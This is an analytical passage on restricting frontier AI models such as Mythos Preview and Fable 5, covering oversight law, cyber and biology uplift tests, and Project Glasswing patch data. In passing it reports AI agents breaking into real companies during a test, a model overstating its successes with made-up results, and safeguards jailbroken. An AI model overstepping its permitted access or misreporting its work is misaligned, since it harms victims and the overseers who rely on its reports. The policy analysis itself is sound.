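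But the people who know most about a model also gain most from releasing it. On 12 June, Anthropic mentioned a demonstration that found a few minor flaws. It did not say until 30 June that Fable 5 had also written exploit code. The omission may have been innocent, since the company had received little information on 12 June and other models could write the same code. Still, a company trying to get its product back on sale is not a neutral judge of how serious a jailbreak is.

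### The case for public control

*How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) made the case for public control a year before the order. It argues that private companies should not be the only ones to decide what is safe enough, because everyone bears the risk of a dangerous model. Governments already refuse to let makers of food and medicines be the sole judges of their own products. When Google reported in 2025 that a Gemini model had passed its early-warning level for cyberattacks, the researchers found it "chilling" that Google alone had decided where the threshold was, whether the model had crossed it and what to do next. They want government, academics and civil society to help set thresholds in advance, with a margin for error, and developers to refuse to release a model that comes too close to one.

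The argument applies to withholding a model as well as releasing one. When Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing, it also chose who would go without Mythos Preview. If criminals attack a hospital whose software no member has searched for vulnerabilities, its patients bear the consequences of a decision they had no say in.

The June order put the government in charge but gave the public very little control. Lutnick wrote privately to one company, and the people who lost access learned about it afterwards. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters instead of open rules for everyone. Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants oversight to sit in "a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI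 rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*).

Anthropic says it wants a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". That would be better than what happened in June, but some of the evidence will have to stay secret, because a detailed test for help with bioweapons could help someone make them. Tech Policy Press suggests that officials keep the test classified but publish a simpler measure, such as computing power, so that developers can at least tell whether they face a review.

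### The case for openness

Advocates of openness want neither a company nor a government to control access. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024) that publishing models keeps power from concentrating in a few companies and makes AI safer because many people can examine it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) found too little research to establish the marginal risk of open models. Independent researchers can also study an open model without anyone's permission, so an open release would have avoided the dispute that Jeremy Howard and others had with Anthropic over its hidden limits.

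The argument about power looks stronger after June. Because of a single letter, hundreds of millions of people lost access to two models in less than five hours, and no government could have done that to copies on people's own computers. The blog post *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* warns that an authoritarian government could use such a delay to change how models describe the world. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but argues that only publishing the models and how they were trained could prove that it hasn't.

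Restriction also leaves most defenders without the best tools. Moussouris told Axios that every AI model needs to help defenders in the way Amazon's report described, or defence will not keep up with attacks. Even Anthropic expected far more defenders to need such tools than it had let into Project Glasswing.

The main reply is that nobody can recall published weights. When Amazon found a jailbreak, Anthropic could train a new classifier and apply it to every user. Moonshot could not do the same for copies of its open-weight Kimi models. Because nobody can switch off an open model, its users are protected from an unjustified shutdown order, but a terrorist could also keep using it despite a justified one. Zuckerberg himself wrote in 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source.

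Openness is therefore easiest to defend for a model that adds little to what people can already download. Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws that Fable 5 found in Amazon's tests, so another equally capable open model would have added little danger. Publishing Mythos Preview in April would have added much more, because nobody else had released anything like it and thousands of the flaws it had found were still unpatched.

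### What the law requires before release

The law leaves much of the decision to the developer. The entries below for the European Union and California are based on *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an analysis by the law firm CMS that predates the June order.

| Jurisdiction | Before release | Who decides whether the risk is acceptable | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
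| European Union | Assess and reduce systemic risks; companies that signed the code of practice must finish two weeks before release | The developer, though the European Commission can carry out its own evaluation | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover |
| California | Assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and review the results when deciding whether to deploy | The developer | Up to $1 million per violation |
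| US federal practice | No general statutory duty; developers may offer the government a model for up to 30 days | Formally the developer, after officials have reviewed the model | None for declining, but Commerce has used export controls |

In April, Anthropic reported revenue at an annual rate of $30 billion. At that rate, the maximum Californian fine equals about 18 minutes of revenue, while the European maximum would be $900 million. The Commission was due to gain the power to impose such fines on developers of the most capable models on 2 August 2026. Californian law does not expressly forbid developers to release a model that poses a catastrophic risk. The European code allows a release only if the risk is acceptable, but the developer is the first to judge whether it is.

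European duties apply mainly when a company puts a model on the European market, so CMS was unsure whether they covered Mythos Preview. None of these rules requires a company to release a model or give it to a particular hospital or bank, so companies have even more discretion over withholding a model than over releasing one.

Trump's order of 2 June told agencies to design a voluntary review and a classified test of hacking ability, and put the National Security Agency in charge of deciding which models it covers. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system without a statute. Senator Bernie Sanders said the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans".

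On 4 August officials went through the resulting framework with leading AI companies but did not publish it. Mills reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable rules for advanced AI, objected: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October.

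The framework reportedly limits employees' access to a model while the government reviews it. That goes further than most rules on release, which don't address harm a model causes before release. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and a review just before launch would have come too late to prevent it.

It also leaves out open models, even though nobody can switch them off after release, as a company can with a closed model. One reason may be that many of the strongest open models come from China, where developers have little incentive to volunteer for an American review. American law is another obstacle. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the constitutional right to free speech probably does not protect model weights, but it classifies limits on publishing them as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens, which American courts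 rarely allow. Nolan reports that some smaller developers are unhappy with the exemption because they expect customers to prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

Several bills in Congress would change this. The FRONTIER Act would give oversight to a civilian-led body, and another bill would require independent audits. A third, the AI Kill Switch Act, followed OpenAI's accident in July. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that a Democrat and a Republican introduced it together. A draft federal law would temporarily override some state rules, according to Pillsbury, so companies could end up with fewer duties than they have now.

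### Evaluators inside the companies

Both companies have voluntarily given outsiders access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six employees of the nonprofit METR access much like its own staff's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

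OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR and three other organisations that test or study AI models: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. If an assessor finds a serious problem a week before a launch and agrees to delay publication by two months, the public learns of it when millions of people are already using the model.

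METR's October assessment of Anthropic showed that redactions can matter as much, although METR was at least free to tell readers that something was missing.

Unlike a bank examiner, who works for an authority that can order a bank to change what it does, METR can only publish its findings and hope that the company, its customers or a government will act. The company still makes the decision, though embedded evaluators can make it better informed and harder to misrepresent.

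## Whether the warnings were accurate

OpenAI had run few experiments to support its warnings about GPT-2, but there is much more evidence about Mythos Preview and its successors. A warning may claim that a model has a dangerous skill, that the skill would let attackers do significantly more than they already could, or that the harm would be catastrophic. These are separate claims, since a model can do well on hacking tests without helping a professional hacker much, and it can help thousands of petty criminals without causing a catastrophe.

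### Anthropic's own tests

The Firefox test helped to alarm Anthropic and has drawn some of the sharpest technical criticism. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147, with five attempts per group. In each attempt, the model had to pick a promising flaw and build a working exploit. It succeeded in 181 of 250 attempts, or 72.4%.

Almost every success used the same two flaws, whichever group of crashes the model started from. The 181 successes are therefore closer to two break-ins repeated many times than to 181 different ones. Anthropic also ran the test without those two flaws, and critics put the success rate in that version below 5%. The system card plots the result without stating the figure in its text, where Anthropic writes only that Mythos Preview still beat its earlier models. (Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already patched the two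 flaws, but this matters little because it had patched the others in the test too.)

This weakens any claim that the model can exploit most of the flaws it finds, but an attacker needs only one working exploit. The gap between the models also remains, because Opus 4.6 had originally found the crashes and still almost never wrote a working exploit.

The critics are also right about the test environment. It contained the part of Firefox that runs code from web pages, but not the sandbox that normally confines that code or the browser's other defences, which a real attacker would also have to get through. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview got through such defences in a separate case, with an exploit that chained four flaws, but they could not publish details of flaws that were still unpatched. For some of their unpublished findings, they released cryptographic fingerprints, short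 codes that let anyone check later that a document has not changed. These can prove that Anthropic had a document in April, but not that the document was correct.

Anthropic also ran each model once on roughly 7,000 entry points into about a thousand open-source projects. It graded the worst crash from each run from 1 to 5, where 5 meant full control of the program. Opus 4.6's worst crash was a single level 3, while Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully patched programs. This test measures general ability better than the Firefox test because the targets were varied and the model did not start from known crashes. But a success rate of about one in 700 sounds much less alarming than the 72.4% from the Firefox test.

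Anthropic's count of thousands of serious flaws is partly an extrapolation. Its contractors checked 198 of the model's reports by hand and gave 89% of them the same severity rating the model had. Carlini and colleagues estimated the total by assuming contractors would agree with the remaining reports at the same rate.

### Tests by the UK government

In the UK AI Security Institute's own tests, Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. The institute also tested whether models could take over a simulated company network, a 32-step attack that it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

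At first the model could not finish a second simulation, which focused on industrial control systems. Later, the version Anthropic gave its partners finished it in three of ten attempts, according to *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. No other model the institute tested had finished it.

The simulations were easier than a real attack because the institute gave the model access to the network at the start, nobody was defending the network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. According to Anthropic's system card, outside testers found that an early version could not break out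 of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date patches.

In OpenAI's accident in July, its agents broke into at least two real companies. Some AI agents can evidently get past the defences of a working business, which a simulation couldn't have shown.

### What Mozilla found

In April Mozilla released Firefox 150 with fixes for 271 security flaws that Mythos Preview had identified. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* rates 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April, compared with roughly 20 to 30 a month in 2025. It also published a sample of the bug reports, so outsiders can judge some of the findings.

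This is strong evidence that the flaws were real, because Mozilla had no reason to spend its engineers' time on imaginary ones. It is weaker evidence that attackers could have used them, because Mozilla generally doesn't build exploits to check. It rates a flaw by the kind of crash it causes and assumes that somebody could exploit it with enough effort. Mozilla says a single high-severity flaw is usually not enough to compromise the browser, because an attacker still has to get through other layers of defense. Its logs also showed the model repeatedly trying a route that an earlier redesign had closed.

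The model wasn't the only reason for the high number, either. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, noted in Mozilla's April announcement that Opus 4.6 had found only 22 security flaws in Firefox 148. Mythos Preview found about twelve times as many in Firefox 150, but in the meantime Mozilla had built a system that ran many copies of a model in parallel, had them check whether suspected flaws were real, and removed duplicates. Mozilla developed this system with Opus 4.6, which was already finding an impressive number of unknown flaws. A fairer comparison would run Opus 4.6 on Firefox 150 with the same system and budget, but nobody has published one.

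### Recognising a flaw and finding one

Sceptics have widely cited a test in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* by Stanislav Fort, chief scientist of AISLE, a company that sells AI tools for finding and fixing flaws. Fort took a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, one of Anthropic's headline examples, and showed the function that contained it to eight cheap models, most of them with open weights. All eight spotted the flaw, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens. On the harder 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, only one of the eight worked out the whole problem, even though the prompt hinted at where to look.

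Fort's models had an easier task than Mythos Preview. If someone hands you one function and asks what is wrong with it, you know where to look and have good reason to expect a problem. An operating system has millions of lines of code, and almost all of them are fine. Finding a flaw there means choosing which parts to examine and, above all, not reporting flaws in the sound ones.

A reader pointed out that one of the small models also reported a flaw in the repaired version of the FreeBSD code. Fort then tested six models on both versions, three times each. They found the flaw in the original every time but also reported one in the repaired code in 12 of 18 runs. In a program with 10,000 functions, ten of them seriously flawed, a model that caught all ten but also flagged two-thirds of the sound functions would produce about 6,660 false alarms, making the real flaws hard to find. Fort wrote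 that his experiments did not show open models discovering and exploiting the flaw from start to finish.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) compared how well AI models identify flaws in complete files and in isolated functions. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, gave five models the complete files that contained the two flaws and let each try eight times per flaw. None fully identified either flaw, though a few attempts came close. When Semgrep showed them only the function containing the FreeBSD flaw, the three leading commercial models recognised the nature of the flaw in every attempt.

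Cheap models do better with more help, however. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner that gives a model each file in turn, with a briefing on what the file does, and then makes it recheck any suspected flaws several times. With this scanner, one small open model found the FreeBSD flaw in the full 1,653-line file in all three runs, and did not falsely report it in the repaired version. Fort then scanned the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, and hundreds of suspected flaws survived the rechecking. He reviewed the best 30 to 40 with the help of coding assistants and found several real bugs, including a memory error about 26 years old whose severity was still uncertain. All of this took a weekend and cost less than $100.

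So cheap models can find some unknown flaws without anyone pointing them out, as long as a skilled person builds the system and checks the results. Fort doesn't report rediscovering the subtler OpenBSD flaw this way. Stronger public models can apparently find that flaw too. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* reports that Opus 4.6 reproduced it, though both Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 only partly reproduced two of Anthropic's other examples.

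Mythos Preview also disappointed in at least one conspicuous case. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, expected a long list of problems but got one low-severity flaw and four false alarms. Earlier AI tools had found a dozen or more flaws. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a professional penetration tester, quotes Stenberg calling the model "an amazingly successful marketing stunt", but replies that curl is among the most thoroughly checked open-source programs and gives attackers fewer openings than a browser does. That is reasonable, but Stenberg's result still suggests that the earlier tools had left little for the new model to find.

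Semgrep's later comparison, *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos*, ranked Mythos 15th of 17 by the share of known flaws it found. The test covered only one type of web flaw, and Semgrep graded Mythos by a different method from the others.

### Where Mythos Preview was ahead

Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance at exploiting flaws, but that its advantage at finding them was unclear. Project Glasswing sharply increased spending on searching for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones with that money. Epoch AI did think the new model raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better, which saves people a lot of checking.

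Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend at exploits (90% confidence interval three to thirteen months) and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models equal, partly because they relied on results from an early version of Mythos Preview or on tests where both models scored near the maximum. On a harder test with 41 flaws in the engine that runs web code in Chrome, Mythos Preview achieved the most serious level of exploit on 16 to 18, and GPT-5.5 on one or two.

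Older models could also write exploits, though. The critical blog flyingpenguin reports that an outside group, Calif, used Opus 4.6 to write two working exploits for the FreeBSD flaw in about four hours, nine days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The flaw was already public, so the model did not have to find it. The blog also suspected that Opus 4.6 had discovered the flaw, but its post *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* notes that Carlini has since confirmed that Mythos Preview did.

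The best evidence therefore supports the reason Cheng and colleagues stressed for the limited release, that the model could turn flaws into complete attacks. The criticism does more to weaken the idea that only Mythos Preview could have found the flaws. Later models have kept the lead in exploitation. On a test of complete simulated operations, Mythos 5 finished 36.7% of its runs, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Opus 4.8.

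### How much this helps an attacker

None of the tests above measures uplift, because none compares people who have the model with people who don't. Anthropic reports that engineers without security training got a working exploit overnight, which suggests uplift, but there was no comparison group.

A novice probably gains more from these models than a professional does. Many break-ins exploit a reused password or an outdated machine rather than a new flaw, and skilled criminals already know how to do that. Cost matters to them as well. In a report that the penetration tester's essay cites, XBOW, a security company with access to Mythos Preview, found the model substantially better at spotting possible flaws but thought the much cheaper GPT-5.5 was probably the better choice for most work.

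There is some direct evidence of misuse, though it concerns a weaker model. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. The model carried out most of the operation, but its output also overstated its successes and sometimes included made-up results. This is Anthropic's account of its own product, but it shows that capable attackers found a model worth using months before Mythos Preview existed, which makes it hard to argue that a better one would be no use to them.

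Whether the harm would be catastrophic is mostly guesswork. Ryan Greenblatt's estimates of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars were low-confidence guesses, and Anthropic itself rated catastrophic risk from Mythos Preview as low under its own narrow definition. The public launch of GPT-5.5 led to no disaster, as sceptics point out, but this is weak evidence of what an unrestricted Mythos Preview would have done, because GPT-5.5 came with safeguards and was much worse at writing exploits. Epoch AI's more modest forecast is easier to defend. The organisation expects that wide access to such skills would force people to patch software much faster to avoid a large increase in successful attacks.

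### Novices in a laboratory

In biology, researchers have run the kind of experiment that is missing for hacking. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a real laboratory on tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus, using a harmless virus. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and had their safety classifiers switched off.

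Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%), and the difference was not significant. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected AI to more than double the success rate, from 12% to 27%.

This does not prove that the models were useless, because so few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have detected it only about 36% of the time. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks afterwards and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI was a hindrance, to 2.62. People with AI also got further on average, and at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more of them reached the step than people without AI.

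Several findings suggest why the models were of limited help. The models often gave wrong answers about which materials to use, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, the task on which AI seemed to help most. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, presumably because it's easier to learn manual skills by watching someone use them.

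The trial is a rare direct check on a company's precautions. It included Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released that May with special safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make weapons. Judging by the trial, any help the model gave was modest. A precaution can still be sensible when the danger turns out to be smaller than feared, and even a small increase in a novice's chances would matter a great deal if the result were a pandemic.

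The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of making a weapon. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to buy materials or combine the separate tasks into one project. But they were beginners at using AI, with four hours of training, and 40% of those with AI never showed a model a picture of their work. More practised users might have got more help from the models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

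### Trained biologists and newer models

The novices' result doesn't directly apply to Mythos, which is about a year newer, or to experts, who can catch a model's mistakes and ask better questions. Anthropic has tested both, but mostly in written exercises.

In one trial for the Mythos Preview system card, biologists with doctorates had 16 hours to write a plan for a difficult virology procedure. Graders checked each plan for 18 possible errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 errors on average, significantly fewer than a group with only the internet. Nobody produced a plan that would have worked. The groups were small, and people using Opus 4.6 made more errors (6.6) than an earlier group using the older Opus 4.5 (5.6). The earlier group had an extra day to spread their hours over.

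Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists to judge how much Mythos Preview could help someone build a weapon. The median score was 2 out of 4, meaning that the model would save an expert meaningful time. Two specialists compared using it to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and none gave it the top mark. Several thought the model helped most in the areas they knew least about. One suggested this was because people are worse at spotting errors outside their own field.

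In June Anthropic gave new evidence to justify Fable 5's broad restrictions on biology. Without special training for the task, its models had predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a simple virus's outer shell better than AI systems built for work on proteins. Doctors use the virus to deliver gene therapy. The models could not have memorised the answers, because Anthropic had used unpublished data. This is good evidence of scientific skill but much weaker evidence of uplift, because making a dangerous virus takes much more than predicting one property of a virus. Anthropic itself described shell assembly as the simplest trait to predict in this setting.

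The company's conclusions go beyond the results of that test. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* claims that the model can outperform experts on some highly complex tasks and could give a malicious user capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". The exercise in which general microbiologists beat plant-disease specialists partly supports the claim about expertise. The claim about malicious users is harder to check. Anthropic said in April that it measures biological uplift against the tools available in 2023. That comparison shows little about how much risk a release in 2026 would add.

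Anthropic has consistently judged that its models fall short of its higher threshold, which concerns weapons worse than any seen before. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, notes that this judgement depends heavily on labour-intensive tests. To the reviewers' knowledge, Anthropic had last introduced an automated test for the threshold in May. Slow, expensive tests are a problem when a company releases a new model every couple of months. In November Anthropic judged the same of Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

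Few people doubt that an engineered pandemic could kill millions, whereas experts and others dispute the worst plausible result of a wave of hacking. But nobody has measured how much a current model raises the chance that someone makes such a pathogen and releases it. A written plan is only the beginning of that work, and the one large trial that took people into a laboratory used older models, from 2025.

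## What restriction did to defenders, attackers and rivals

Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview so that defenders could fix flaws before attackers had a model as good at exploiting them. On 29 September 2026, less than six months after Anthropic announced Mythos, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in the company's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that such models "have now arrived". They meant GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai. Whether the head start worked depends largely on how many dangerous flaws defenders had removed by then. The published figures come from two separate searches, so they are easy to misread.

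### What the defenders found

The partners in Project Glasswing mostly search their own software. In May Anthropic reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them that severe, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives a total of at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities between April and July. Anthropic based that figure on a survey of only some partners and expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

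Anthropic itself also searches open-source software for flaws. By 22 May its models had reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and confirmed 1,094 (62.4%) as real and serious.

Outsiders can follow only the search for flaws in open-source software. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can quietly patch their own products, and those repairs don't appear in Anthropic's public records. So the public knows roughly how many flaws the partners found but not how many they fixed. The number fixed would be the best evidence of whether Project Glasswing worked.

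### What share of the flaws defenders fixed

In June Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that there was "something fishy about the data". Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, has tracked the numbers since April. On 8 September Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 26,153 findings, of which 2,736 (10.5%) had reached Anthropic's public ledger. Anthropic had reported slightly under 10% of all findings to the software's maintainers, and the ledger marked 202 (0.8%) as fixed.

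These are shares of everything Anthropic's models had flagged in open-source code. They leave out the flaws partners found, so they don't show that defenders had fixed under 1% of Glasswing's total findings. They also include many findings that nobody had checked. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), outside reviewers had examined only 5,008 by late August, about a fifth of the total.

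The number of repairs is uncertain too. Garrity noticed that Anthropic's dashboard gave 421 flaws as patched while its ledger gave 202. Cornelißen explains that the dashboard includes any flaw for which the maintainers have published a fix, even if they never answered Anthropic's report. By 2 November the two figures were 629 and 217, and the choice of figure and total makes a large difference to the percentage:

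| Open-source repairs, 2 November | Share of all 37,966 findings | Share of the 5,087 reported to maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| 217 marked as fixed in the ledger | 0.6% | 4.3% |
| 629 patched, according to the dashboard | 1.7% | 12.4% |

The share of reported flaws that have been fixed better measures how maintainers are coping, since they can't fix a flaw that nobody has told them about. The share of all findings that have been fixed is more relevant to an attacker, who doesn't care whether a flaw is still waiting for review. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity calls the results "damning" because Anthropic had recorded only 15 more fixes in two months. On the dashboard's broader definition, the increase was 208, still small next to 11,813 new findings.

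### Five hundred months

If maintainers fix 1% of the flaws in five months and continue at that rate, they will need 500 months, or nearly 42 years, to fix them all. Based on the 421 repairs on the dashboard in September, they would need about 26 years. Both estimates assume that nobody finds more flaws, but between September and November Anthropic's models reported about 57 new ones for every additional repair on the dashboard, and at that rate the backlog would never clear.

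Assuming a constant repair rate is probably too pessimistic, because many reports were recent and maintainers had not yet had time to act on them. Defenders also don't need to fix everything. If the worst 1% of flaws account for half the damage attackers could do, fixing those flaws would prevent half the damage, while fixing a random 1% would prevent only 1% of it on average. Even a single repair can be valuable. In the open-source search, Mythos Preview found a flaw in WolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use, that would have let an attacker forge certificates and run a convincing fake of a bank's website. The flaw now has a patch.

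Claude's ratings don't help volunteers much in deciding which flaws to fix first, because Claude rates most of them as urgent. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Garrity found that Claude called 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. A working exploit would be a better guide, since it proves that an attacker could use the flaw, and writing exploits was Mythos Preview's greatest strength. But Anthropic can't safely circulate thousands of exploits, and somebody still has to check each one.

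### Why some repairs were faster

Companies have fixed flaws in their own code much faster than volunteers have fixed open-source software. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports Anthropic's count for its own systems, which is about 29 times the number of open-source patches on its dashboard. The two counts are not strictly comparable, because an internal security issue may be as simple as a wrong setting. Customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic tool that ran on an older public model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Anthropic says they were fast because they were repairing their own code and did not have to go through a volunteer maintainer.

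Microsoft, a Glasswing partner, has also released far more patches. Brinqa, a security vendor, counted 167, 120, 200, 570, 400 and 966 flaws fixed in Microsoft's six monthly updates after the Glasswing announcement. Glasswing probably accounts for some of that increase, but Microsoft had other AI tools, and outside researchers were also using such tools to report flaws to the company.

Open-source maintainers were already short of time, and by May some had asked Anthropic to slow down. In October the company launched OSS Scanner, a free service that scans projects whose maintainers sign up. According to Cornelißen, the scanner had produced more than 29,000 possible flaws, and nearly 5,000 reports had gone to maintainers without human review, at the projects' request. Maintainers get these reports sooner but have to check them themselves. VulnCheck says curl's maintainers rejected 19 of the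 34 published reports, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Since 26 October curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only in public, because of the "avalanche" it receives from all sources.

Delay also lets other people find the same flaws. Garrity identified 18 that maintainers had already patched before Anthropic reported them. In the ledger, duplicates rose from two in September to 1,654 in November, though some of these may be repeat finds by Anthropic's own models. Because others can find the same flaws, Anthropic shortened its deadlines on 16 November. From January, maintainers will normally have 30 days instead of 90 to fix a serious flaw before the details become public, according to Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). Anthropic will publish the full technical details 30 days after a patch comes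 out, instead of 45.

The old timetable could use up most of the head start. GLM-5.3's weights were public by early September, about five months after the announcement of Mythos Preview. If a flaw needed the full 135 days under the old rules, its maintainer had to receive the report by late April for users to be safe by then. Under the new 60-day timetable, a report in early July would have been soon enough. But volunteer maintainers don't have more hours to work on fixes because the deadline is shorter, and if they miss it, publication helps attackers.

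Anthropic (2026) conceded on 8 October that its work with the Glasswing partners had not "yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". The head start probably helped companies with large security teams. In open-source software, the evidence suggests that Anthropic found flaws much faster than anyone could deal with them.

### What attackers gained

Bloomberg reported on 21 April that a few users in a private channel on the chat service Discord had gained unauthorized access to Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. This became public only because somebody talked. A spy or a criminal would have had good reason to keep quiet, so the known cases are a minimum. Still, a handful of intruders is far fewer than the millions who could have used a public model.

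Restriction also made the model harder to copy. Anthropic had already caught large-scale attempts to distill Claude, which means training another model on a huge number of its answers. Withholding Mythos Preview probably blocked most such attempts for nine weeks. Once Fable 5 came out, copiers could target a public model again. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 about six weeks after Fable 5 returned from its suspension, which would have left little time to collect answers and train on them. Fable 5 also passed most hacking questions to a weaker model. Copying Fable 5 is therefore probably not the main source of GLM-5.3's hacking skills, though the timing doesn't rule out that it helped.

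Attackers can now download Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which comes close to Mythos Preview on at least one measure. Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in making open models look dangerous, but the US government's testers at CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations. Results from the security research firm Irregular are less alarming. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. That was the firm's best result for an open model, but behind the leading models.

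The public record shows little sign of the wave of attacks that Anthropic feared. Nathan Lambert, whom Blanco cites, saw no serious attacks publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out. He thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. VulnCheck had tracked 442 published flaws found by Anthropic, and it knew of attacks on only two, one in a publishing system and the other in a file server. JD Work had expected a rush to use up private stocks of unknown flaws, but Microsoft's updates show no sign of one. Brinqa's monthly counts of flaws that attackers were already using were two, zero, one, two, one and two over the six months.

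Garrity infers that the danger was exaggerated. But attackers would also have exploited almost none of the flaws if Glasswing had worked perfectly, because defenders would have fixed them first. The 442 flaws are the published ones, most of which presumably had patches by then, so they are weak evidence about the thousands that remain secret. Nobody can count attacks that victims haven't noticed, or tell from most attacks which model the attacker used. Attackers have been trying to use AI, however. Anthropic's *Security* page lists a September report on malicious operations it had disrupted over the previous eight months.

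A fairly simple experiment would distinguish these explanations better than the attack statistics do. Researchers could run GLM-5.3 on the April and September versions of programs that Glasswing partners maintain, and of similar programs from companies outside the project. If the model found far fewer usable flaws in the partners' September versions than in their April ones, and the other companies' programs showed no such improvement, the head start would explain the difference. If both groups improved equally, general progress in AI tools would be the more likely explanation.

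### What restriction cost other defenders

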